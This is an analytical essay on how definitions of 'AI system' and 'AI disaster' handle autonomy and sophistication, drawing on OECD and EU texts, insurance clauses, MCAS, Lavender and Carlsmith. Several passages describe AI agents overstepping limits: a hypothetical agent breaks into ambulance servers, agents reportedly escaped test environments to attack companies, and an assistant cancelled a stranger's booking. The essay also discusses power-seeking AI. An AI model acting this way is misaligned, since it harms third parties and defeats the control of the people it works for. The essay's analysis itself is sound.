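# Must an AI system be autonomous or sophisticated to count as a cause of a disaster?

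## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI-caused disaster is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes large-scale harm. Forecasters, legislators, insurers and journalists use the idea but disagree about which events it covers. Some would limit it to harm from an advanced system, or from one that acted without human direction. Others would count any event to which an AI system contributed, even if the system was simple and a person was firmly in charge. The disagreement becomes hard to ignore when someone has to pay a claim or settle a bet after a deadly disaster.

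In an invented case, an attacker wants to get into the computer network of a hospital group and has the email addresses of its 40,000 staff. A small model, which a marketing firm built years ago from the results of old campaigns, scores each address by how likely its owner is to click on a link. The attacker emails the 500 highest scorers. One of them clicks, and the attacker uses that person's account to lock the systems of thirty hospitals. Over the next two weeks, 200 patients die who would otherwise have lived.

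This case can be accurately described as one in which software that had learned from data found the way in and 200 people died, or as one in which a criminal planned and carried out an attack and at one point sorted a list. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was an AI disaster, because they differ on what counts as an AI system, what link is required between the system and the harm, and how large the harm must be. Anyone who answers the question takes a position on all three, usually without saying so.

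### What counts as an AI system

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a programmer supplies examples instead of writing rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts a set of numbers until the output fits the examples. The result is a model. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of the trained numbers and the structure that combines them, while a system also includes the parts around the model, such as the interface that takes in inputs and passes on outputs. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals.

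Most official definitions of an AI system also come from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 countries), as Sun and colleagues found when they traced the wording of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. By the OECD definition, an AI system runs on a machine and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. The hospital attacker's model takes in facts about an address and outputs a prediction, so it probably qualifies. People disagree about how much simpler a program could be and still qualify. Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, pointed out that even a statistical model might meet the similar definition used by the insurer WR Berkley.

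### The OECD's incident, serious incident and disaster

The OECD has a separate set of terms for harmful events, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out. Each term covers part of the one before it:

- An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the use, development or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or other legally protected rights (labour and intellectual property rights among them), or to property, communities or the environment.
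- A serious AI incident is one with graver harm of the same sorts: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
- An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts the way a community or society functions, to a degree that "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" without outside help.

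Near misses fall outside all three. The OECD calls them AI hazards.

These definitions set no minimum level of autonomy or sophistication. The word "indirectly" covers a system whose output passes through several people before anyone is harmed, and the OECD's wording, "one or more AI systems", has no qualifier such as "advanced". Perset and Aranda also specify that "use" includes intentional misuse, so an event still counts if a criminal was involved. If the scoring model is an AI system and its use led to the deaths, the hospital attack is a serious AI incident.

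The second "if" is harder because the OECD doesn't define "leads to." Suppose that without the model, the attacker would have written to all 40,000 staff and someone would have clicked anyway. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would not count this case. It requires a clear chain of events from the AI system's behavior to the harm, and that the harm would not have occurred without that behavior. It is not enough that the AI was part of a larger system that did damage.

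Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, suggest a different test for software that has no physical body. They count the human decisions that must follow the software's output before harm occurs. In the hospital case there are perhaps three: the attacker sends the emails, an employee clicks, and the attacker locks the systems. The software bears direct responsibility if the count is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the possible harm. They give no figures for the threshold and would leave each case to a panel of developers, academics and legislators. Oddly, the size of the harm then helps determine whether the link is close enough. With the same three human decisions, the scoring model might be directly responsible for 200 deaths but not for a stolen payroll.

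The OECD adapted its disaster test from the definitions that the United Nations and the Red Cross use for floods and earthquakes. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale" that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. The point about capacity to cope appears only in a note. The OECD moved it into the definition itself but kept the word "may", so it is unclear whether an event that a community handled comfortably could still be a disaster.

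Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths. Thirty hospitals in one region turning patients away for two weeks would very likely qualify. Two hundred deaths in separate car crashes across a continent might not disrupt any community, although Perset and Aranda allow small incidents to add up to a serious one. Some rules use numbers instead. California's SB 53, for example, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that such thresholds provide a clear trigger but exclude harms that fall below them, which would include a data breach with documented psychological harm to 10,000 users.

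### Who needs a definition

Forecasters need a rule that different people will apply the same way years later. In August 2021, a user of the forum LessWrong was drafting a question about whether AI would precipitate an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032. The user asked for examples in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* One reply brought up MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing airliners that people blame for more than 100 deaths, and asked how much "AI" a similar system would have to include to count. The user did not feel able to judge. The commenter explained that MCAS itself was not AI, and that the worry was a future system with a weak AI component that performs reasonably well but is poorly integrated into a larger machine. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI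 malfunction*, has the same thresholds and adds the word "malfunction". That word appears to exclude the hospital attack, since the scoring model worked as it should.

The people who keep incident databases want to learn from failures, so they lose little by including doubtful cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". Its annotators are instructed to select "maybe" when they cannot tell an AI system from ordinary automation or hand-written rules. A claims adjuster cannot answer "maybe", and neither can a legislator, whose definition determines who owes what to whom. Sidhu and colleagues observe that recent laws tend to define narrower categories of harm and leave the general word "incident" undefined.

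A broad definition lengthens the record in a database, but in an insurance exclusion clause it reduces the cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional clause excluding injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The clause covers models that can create "content or responses", and lawyers could dispute whether a click score is a response. The insurance broker Marsh has argued against broad exclusions. Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, said that where AI merely develops an existing risk it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" to the outcome (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

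After an event, the public mostly wants to know what it is evidence of. The LessWrong question was partly about this, since it sought "fire-alarm scenarios", events that would make the risks of AI plain to people outside the field. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied that such events would be smoke at best, because people can always argue about what smoke means. The hospital attack would support his point, since it would be fairly good evidence of what a criminal can do with cheap software but poor evidence about whether advanced AI is becoming dangerous.

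Because these purposes differ so much, there is little reason to expect one definition to suit everyone. We can still state clearly which condition a given definition imposes, and two of these conditions are easy to confuse.

### Autonomy and sophistication

Sophistication is how advanced a model is. People judge it by the model's technique, training computation, generality or measured ability. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person who directs, approves or can stop each act. Four hypothetical cases, each with 200 deaths to keep the size of the harm constant, show that the two are separate.

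A controller sets the pressure valves at a chemical plant. It uses a few dozen numbers, fitted to old plant records, to turn sensor readings into valve settings several times a second. No operator approves the settings, and nobody could step in fast enough to stop one from taking effect. A sensor drifts, the wrong valve opens, and gas reaches the next town.

An engineer at a water utility asks one of the most capable chatbots on the market how much of a treatment chemical to add after a flood. The answer is wrong by a factor of ten. The engineer reads it, finds it plausible and sets the pumps by hand.

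The scoring model. This is the hospital attack.

In one hypothetical case, a logistics company gives an advanced agent the job of cutting its computing costs. Without being told to, and without anyone noticing, the agent breaks into the servers of a regional ambulance dispatch service and moves the company's workload onto them, and emergency calls go unanswered for one night. An uninstructed break-in like this is no longer far-fetched. Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their agents escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without instruction.

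A sophistication condition is a rule that only harm from an advanced enough model counts as AI-caused. An autonomy condition is a rule that only harm from a system acting without human direction counts. They sort the cases differently:

| Case | Sophistication | Autonomy | Meets a sophistication condition? | Meets an autonomy condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | low | high | no | yes |
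| Chatbot | high | low | yes | no |
| Scoring model | low | low | no | no |
| Agent | high | high | yes | yes |

A definition is narrow if it requires the AI system to be autonomous, sophisticated, or both. Requiring both leaves only the agent and excludes 600 of the 800 deaths. A broad definition requires only that an AI system contributed to the harm. It covers all four cases, provided that the controller and the scoring model count as AI systems.

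The hospital attack fails both conditions, and it is the only one of the four cases that involved misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. A reader who feels sure that it was not an AI disaster may therefore be objecting to the system's lack of sophistication, to the human direction, or to the crime. If the attacker had instead used a leading chatbot to choose the targets and write the emails, and had approved each email before sending it, the model would have been advanced, but a person would still have directed every step with the same intent. A reader who would call that version an AI disaster was objecting to the lack of sophistication. A reader who still would not is objecting to the human direction or to the crime, and an autonomy condition would capture only the objection to human direction.

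Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capability. Many of the cases involved simple systems built for a single purpose. The database depends on what journalists choose to report, and the cases date from before the agents of 2026, so the finding is a poor guide to where the next large harm will come from. But if a system had to be sophisticated to count as a cause, many of the incidents recorded so far would not count as caused by AI.

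## How simple an AI system may be and still count as AI

Deciding whether a system was advanced enough to cause an AI disaster requires first deciding whether it was AI. The European Union has made the most detailed official attempt to define what counts as AI, because its AI Act places duties on the makers and users of some AI systems but does not cover other software.

### The EU and OECD definitions

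Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), approved in draft that February and adopted in July, split this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software is machine-based. Adaptiveness means learning while in use, and the word "may" makes it optional. Autonomy is compulsory, but a program qualifies even if a person must supply every input, as long as nobody dictates the output. This is much less than an autonomy condition would require. The scoring model from the hospital attack counts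 as autonomous under the Act, although the attacker fed it the addresses and decided what to do with the scores.

The definition therefore distinguishes AI from other software mainly by the word "infers". A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, contrasts AI with software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission counts two kinds of technique as inference. The first is machine learning, and the Commission's examples include a spam filter that learns from labelled emails and a fraud detector that learns from labelled transactions. In the second, older kind, experts write down facts and rules about a subject and the program derives conclusions from them, as early systems for medical diagnosis did.

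The Commission then lists four kinds of program that stay outside the definition, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Aids to mathematical optimization, such as a learned shortcut that speeds up a weather simulation.
- Basic data processing, such as a database query that finds last month's customers.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position by a formula, without having learned from any games.
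- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a program AI, yet it excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It gives expert systems for diagnosis as an example of AI, but some pages later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also suggests that long use is a sign of mere data processing, but its first example of machine learning is a spam filter, and people have been training those since the 1990s. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

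The unclear boundary of the EU AI Act's definition of AI does limited damage within the Act. As the European Commission points out, most AI systems face no requirements under it, because the duties depend on how risky a system's use is. If someone copies the definition into an insurance policy or a forecasting question without that risk test, who gets paid in a borderline case depends on whether the system counts as AI.

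The OECD's definition is worded almost the same as the EU's. It mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a second sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ, so neither is a requirement. It also has no list of exclusions, so a program that infers something trivial is less likely to be excluded under the OECD's definition than under the EU's.

### Where a logistic regression falls

Suppose the hospital attacker's scoring model is a logistic regression, a method that statisticians have used since the 1950s to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With two inputs it looks like this:

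p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here p is the probability that a person clicks, x₁ is 1 if the person clicked on an earlier campaign and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if the person works in billing and 0 if not. An algorithm fits the three b's to the record of who clicked in the past. Suppose the fitted values are −3, 1.2 and 0.8. A billing clerk who has clicked before gets z = −1, which makes p about 27%. A surgeon who has never clicked gets z = −3, which makes p about 5%. The attacker sorts the staff by p and writes to the top 500.

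The attacker could have ranked the same people in cruder or fancier ways, and the definitions treat these differently.

| How the program ranks the addresses | EU definition, with the Commission's exclusions | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst decides on two points for an earlier click and one for working in billing | Out: people wrote all the rules | Probably out |
| By the average past click rate of each person's department | Out: simple prediction | Arguably in |
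| By logistic regression | Disputed | Probably in |
| By a neural network that learned from the same records | In | In |

Logistic regression is disputed because the Commission's wording is ambiguous. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that a regression is itself excluded, or only that a tool for speeding one up is. Law firms advising companies have read it both ways. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* lists "systems like linear regression" among the things that are not AI. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) keeps closer to the original wording and describes the excluded systems as ones that accelerate or approximate such methods. The scoring model doesn't accelerate anything, so that wording would not exclude it.

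The Commission's stated reason supports Hogan Lovells's reading. The Commission concedes that "those models" can infer but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing, which sounds like a description of regressions. But logistic regression is a standard way to build a spam filter, and the Commission is clear that a spam filter is AI. It would be strange if the same arithmetic counted as AI when it predicted spam but not when it predicted clicks. The wording Orrick follows probably leads to the better answer, but an insurer facing claims for 200 deaths would have a respectable argument against it.

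### Four ways to measure sophistication

A sophistication condition requires a second line, between advanced AI systems and other AI systems. There are at least four ways to draw it.

A rule could define AI by technique and count only neural networks, or only generative models, as the insurers' optional exclusion clause does. Such a rule is easy to apply when someone knows how the system works, but after an accident, often nobody outside the company does. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors frequently lack technical facts about the system involved, and that some of these facts are permanently lost, even to the developer. Such categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a scheme drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents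 under "other". "Neural network" is also a very wide category, covering both a program that reads handwritten postcodes and the largest models on the market.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a single figure that the developer knows before release. A logistic regression with twenty inputs, trained on a million old emails, needs perhaps 10^10 operations, which a phone can do in seconds. California law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, ten thousand trillion times as many.

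A threshold of 10^26 training operations can exclude advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, and in many cases "considerably less". The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification that these totals include later stages of training as well as the first, so they don't omit a large share of the compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the disclosure covers only "most" models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold.

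Even if Nesov is right, a compute threshold of 10^26 would classify systems poorly. If the agent that broke into the ambulance dispatch servers had run on one of the Claude models below that threshold, the rule would have put one of the most capable systems in the world in the same class as the logistic regression. Lowering the threshold would help for a while. But as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the models that fall below any fixed threshold become more capable every year.

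One could use generality as the threshold and count only systems that handle many kinds of task. The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, so lawmakers find the idea usable. This threshold would include chatbots and agents but exclude valve controllers and scoring models. It would also exclude a model that only designs proteins, even if it did so better than any chemist, and anyone who worries about engineered diseases would want that model included. There is also no agreed way to measure generality, and a general model may be doing something very narrow when it causes harm, such as calculating a dose of one chemical.

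**Measured ability** is closest to what people mean by "advanced", and the leading companies are still arguing about how to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much damage they can do to a hospital network.

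Tests of practical tasks avoid this objection but have been becoming less useful. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), developers could once use particular test scores to set an upper limit on what their models could do, but by early 2026 this was getting difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research became harder to measure as they grew. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic complaint that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. That is a serious problem for claims that progress is speeding up, but it matters less for a sophistication condition, which only needs to place a system above or below a line.

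A sophistication condition raises a different problem for the simplest systems. The scoring model doesn't predict text, so it has no perplexity, and a valve controller can't take a programming test. Whoever writes the rule has to classify such systems as unsophisticated without measuring them, and in practice will judge them by the technique they use.

### The case for requiring sophistication

People rarely spell out the argument for a sophistication condition. It seems to go like this:

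1. Software now plays some part in most large accidents. If ordinary software could make an accident an AI disaster, nearly all of them would be AI disasters.
2. The official definitions of an AI system do not reliably keep ordinary software out.
3. People want a separate count of AI disasters because they are worried about something that is new about AI.
4. Only advanced models have whatever is new.
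5. So only harm from an advanced enough model should count.

The first two premises are sound, as the dispute over regression suggests, but they support a much weaker claim than the conclusion. A definition can exclude payroll programs and lift controllers by requiring that a system learned its behavior from data or derived it by reasoning from encoded knowledge. A short list of exceptions could exclude averages. A system could meet this definition without being anywhere near the frontier.

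So the argument depends on the last two premises. Not everyone wants a count of what is new. The LessWrong user who was looking for "fire-alarm scenarios" did, but a hospital's insurer does not, since the claims are the same size whether the software was new or old. The fourth premise is doubtful even for people who accept the third, because part of what has changed is that learned software is cheap and built into many ordinary products, and even simple learned models can contribute to large harms.

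Another problem is that what counts as "advanced" keeps changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Because the sample is OpenAI's own, the figures can't be used to rank other companies' models. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four other measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

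A definition that requires sophistication has to specify whether the standard rises as AI systems improve. If it does, the same event could count as caused by AI in one year but not in another. The water utility's chatbot, whose tenfold error in a dose killed 200 people, would count as a cause if the engineer had consulted it in the month of its release, but perhaps not if the utility had still been using the same model three years later. One prediction market requires a "sufficiently advanced" system but doesn't specify which year's standard applies.

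The alternative is to set the required capability in advance, for instance as a named model's scores on named tests. That is workable, and for a bet that runs to 2032 it's clearly better than an adjective such as "sophisticated". But the condition weakens over time, because before long nearly every new language model meets it and it excludes only the old and simple systems it excluded from the start.

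The technique also doesn't determine the size of the harm. In the hospital attack, the analyst's points put people who work in billing and have clicked before at the top, followed by people who have only clicked, people who only work in billing, and everyone else. The logistic regression gives the same order. The attacker would have written to the same kinds of people with either program, and the same 200 patients could have died. The number of deaths depended on how many hospitals shared a network and how long they were locked out of it.

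Someone who favors the condition can fairly reply that it was meant to track only what is new, not damage. But then a low count of disasters under it would be no evidence that AI systems do little harm, though people who quote the count will be tempted to use it that way.

### MCAS, the hard case

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which came up in the LessWrong thread, was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's engineers wrote this rule, and none of it was learned from data.

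On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* quotes the official report on the Ethiopian crash, which describes the same failure in both. A sensor on the left side gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right in the Lion Air crash and about 59 degrees higher in the Ethiopian one. In response, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled against it. The investigators named the "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS as the most probable cause of the Ethiopian crash.

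MCAS was autonomous in the sense that it acted without a pilot's command, but it scores at or near zero on every measure of sophistication. It applied a threshold rule, used no training compute, did only one thing, and could not have taken any test of AI ability. It also falls outside the EU's definition of an AI system because people wrote all of its rules.

The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless counts MCAS as AI. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) says this is because MCAS "makes automated decisions based on sensor data". One explanation in OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) is that it "infers from sensor inputs to adjust flight controls". An AI tool generated these labels, and a notice on each page warns readers not to take the contents as the OECD's official views. The labels still show how the definition could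 become too broad. If acting on a sensor reading is enough for inference, a thermostat is an AI system, and the word "infers" does not exclude simple automation. Another explanation calls MCAS an AI system because of its "autonomous decision-making", but autonomy does not prove that a system is AI, since plenty of ordinary automation also acts without being told.

The AI Incident Database is more careful, though it lists the case too. Its entry reads "Alleged: Boeing developed and deployed an AI system", and an annotator has added that it is "unclear whether the MCAS system relied on machine learning". The database can include MCAS because it requires only an alleged role for an AI system. Paeth and colleagues explain that its editors don't think uncertainty should stop people from reporting incidents, just as it hasn't in aviation. The loose standard becomes a problem if someone uses the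 database to count deaths. The incident description mentions only the 189 people on the Lion Air flight, and the Ethiopian crash appears further down as an unreviewed "variant" of the same entry.

Requiring a system to learn or reason would separate some nearly identical cases. If Boeing's engineers had set the MCAS threshold by fitting a regression to flight records and arrived at the same number, both aircraft would have crashed in the same way, but the 346 deaths would have been attributed to machine learning instead of ordinary software. Any line will produce pairs of cases like this, but one reason to draw it at learning is that a system that learns its behavior may have no written rule for a reviewer to read and object to. MCAS had one, and *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) recounts how internal communications later showed that Boeing's own engineers and test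 pilots had known about the problem well before the crashes. The company let software act on a single faulty sensor and didn't fix it. People who build AI systems into larger machines should study that failure, which is a good reason to keep MCAS in an incident database but not to count its victims as deaths caused by AI.

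## What autonomy is and which harms an autonomy condition excludes

Anyone who writes an autonomy condition has to decide whether acting without a command is enough, or whether the system must also have chosen what to do. MCAS meets only the first standard, because it pushed the noses of two airliners down without a command from the pilots but had no plan. The agent that broke into the ambulance dispatch servers meets both, because it acted unprompted and had worked out how to save its owner money.

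### Autonomy of action, planning and goals

A system has autonomy of action if it acts without a person approving each act. It has autonomy of planning if it chooses the means to an end, and autonomy of goals if it also chooses the end.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and takes the money. The versions separate planning from goals. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only asks it to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the third, without being asked, the system pursues money because it reasons that money would give it more influence over society.

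A system can also have autonomy of planning without autonomy of action, or the reverse. An agent that designs a scheme to cut a company's computing costs but asks for approval before every step has only autonomy of planning. The chemical plant's valve controller acts without approval but plans nothing, so it has only autonomy of action. The ambulance agent had both kinds, but the logistics company gave it its goal.

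Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports a small real case of autonomous planning. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list. The man wanted a place in the class but did not choose that way of getting one.

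The line between planning and goals is harder to draw, because any long plan contains smaller goals. Getting rid of the stranger was a goal of sorts, though it served the man's goal. If autonomy of goals means having a final aim that no person supplied, even the ambulance agent lacks it, and a condition that required it would exclude the clearest case of a system outside anyone's control. So in practice, the choice is between requiring autonomy of action and requiring autonomy of planning.

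### The OECD's four levels

The best-known official scale of autonomy measures only action. The OECD published it in 2022 as part of a framework for classifying AI systems, and took the idea from aviation research.

| Level of action autonomy | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None ("human support") | Uses or ignores the output at will | The chatbot that gave the water engineer a dose |
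| Low ("human in the loop") | Must agree before the system acts | A coding agent that asks before running each command |
| Medium ("human on the loop") | Can veto what the system is about to do | A credit-scoring system at a bank |
| High ("human out of the loop") | Nothing | The valve controller, or a driverless car |

The credit-scoring example is the OECD's own, from a presentation in which the OECD (2022) applied the framework to real kinds of system.

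A level on this scale describes how someone has set a system up, and it can change while the model stays the same. The OECD mentions a fraud detector that freezes bank accounts. A bank could have it send a warning to a clerk, freeze an account once the clerk agrees, freeze it unless the clerk objects within a minute, or freeze it with no clerk involved. If the bank moves from the first arrangement to the last, a wrongly frozen account becomes AI-caused under an autonomy condition, although the software makes the same mistakes as before. There is some reason for this, since the bank has removed the person who might have caught them. But the condition also lets a company choose whether its accidents count as AI-caused, and a company whose insurance excludes autonomous AI has a reason to keep a person in the process, even if that person only presses a button.

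The scale also doesn't distinguish actions that people prescribed from those they didn't, a limit that mattered less in 2022. The OECD describes the act that follows from a system's output as "prescribed by humans". This fits the fraud detector, since people decided in advance that it could only freeze accounts, but nobody prescribed the agent's break-in at the ambulance service. The scale still puts the agent and the valve controller on the same level, because neither waits for approval.

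*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes a scale that ranks security tools by which of four jobs they can do: planning an operation, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and repairing them. In June 2025, the paper still labelled the top level, full autonomy, "aspirational".

### Approval in twenty seconds

How much difference a person in the loop makes depends on what that person does. The best-known test case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the magazine *+972* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender used machine learning to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample,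 found that about 10% of the marks were wrong, and used the system anyway.

An officer still had to approve each target before a strike. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The army disputes this account and says that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine every target independently.

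If the officers are right, Lavender formally had low autonomy, because it could do nothing until a person agreed. But at 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would put some 3,700 people on the list by mistake, and a check of the target's sex would catch only the women among them. An autonomy condition based only on whether somebody approved would exclude all the resulting deaths.

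A better question is whether the approval could have changed the outcome. The reviewer needs enough time and information to notice a mistake, and must sometimes say no. We can check this by comparing how often reviewers refuse with how often the system is wrong. If a system is wrong in a tenth of cases and its reviewers reject one in a thousand, they approve nearly all of its mistakes. Some statutes try to capture this with a test of "meaningful" human oversight.

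The hospital attacker probably never read the list of 500 addresses either, but that case feels different because the attacker wanted to reach anyone who might click. Reading the list would have changed nothing. Careless approval matters when the system may do something the approver would have refused.

In a sense, people also directed Lavender all along. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target, and they decided how short the check could be. Lavender ranked people, much as the hospital attacker's model ranked email addresses, and it planned nothing. It would therefore meet a condition about action if nominal human approval were disregarded, but it would not meet a condition about planning, however little the officers checked its output.

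### The case for an autonomy condition

Supporters of an autonomy condition can start from the ordinary idea that a person who uses a tool to do harm is responsible for that harm. The attacker who locked the hospital systems meant to do it, and calling the deaths AI-caused seems to shift part of the blame to a list of scores. Similarly, in law, a person's free choice can be an intervening act that breaks the causal link between an earlier factor and the harm. There is no such person in the case of the ambulance agent, because nobody chose the break-in. On this view, a machine that acts by itself is a new kind of source of harm, and a count of AI disasters should include only the disasters such machines cause.

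Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most careful account of why this kind of source might be worse. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
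- Strategic awareness: their model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith argues that a system with all three would tend to seek power whatever its objective, because power helps with almost any objective. If the objective were bad, the system would then work against people. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, and doesn't get better at spreading when people learn how to contain it. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised that to more than 10% in May 2022.

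This is a good argument for treating such systems as a separate danger, but a weaker one for an autonomy condition. Carlsmith says he is examining one specific worry and there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about catastrophe. His three properties also include capability, so a definition built on them would require sophistication as well as autonomy. It would exclude the valve controller, which has none of the three properties.

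The main reply to Carlsmith is that the three properties need not all be in the AI system. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that can break into almost any network but never considers anything beyond its assigned task. Officers choose the targets, when to stay hidden and how to react when the other side responds. The officers supply the planning and strategic awareness, and the system supplies the capability. The victims still face an opponent that adapts to their defences, as they would if the software did everything. Because this requires less of the software, it could also happen sooner.

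Software can be a cause of the harm people do with it, even if those people bear all the blame. Such harm is an old problem, that of a dangerous tool in the wrong hands, and it does differ from harm that software does autonomously. Police can arrest officers, courts can try them, and a small staff can direct only so many operations at once, whereas nobody knows how to deter a program. These differences are reasons to record the two kinds of harm separately, because they call for different precautions, but they don't show that the software was not a cause of the harm done with it.

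### Whom people pick out as the cause

Defenders of an autonomy condition could also appeal to how people ordinarily use the word "cause", and psychologists have tested part of the claim that ordinary usage supports them. Carro and Lagnado had about 160 people from Britain and the United States read one version each of the bank-theft story and rate from 0 to 100 how far the AI system and the user had each caused the loss.

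| Version of the story | Average rating of the AI system | Average rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI system chose the means | 80 | 51 |
| AI system chose both | 78 | 48 |

The AI system did the hacking in every version, so its autonomy of action hardly varied. The ratings switched when the system began choosing the means. Whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference. So if an autonomy condition is meant to follow common judgment, it should be about planning.

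Some of the drop from 82 to 51 may reflect the user's innocence more than anything about the machine, because the user who orders a bank hack is a criminal, while the user who asks for money has done nothing wrong. A version in which the user asks the system to ruin a bank but leaves the means to it would help separate the two effects. It would also be closer to how a criminal might use an agent.

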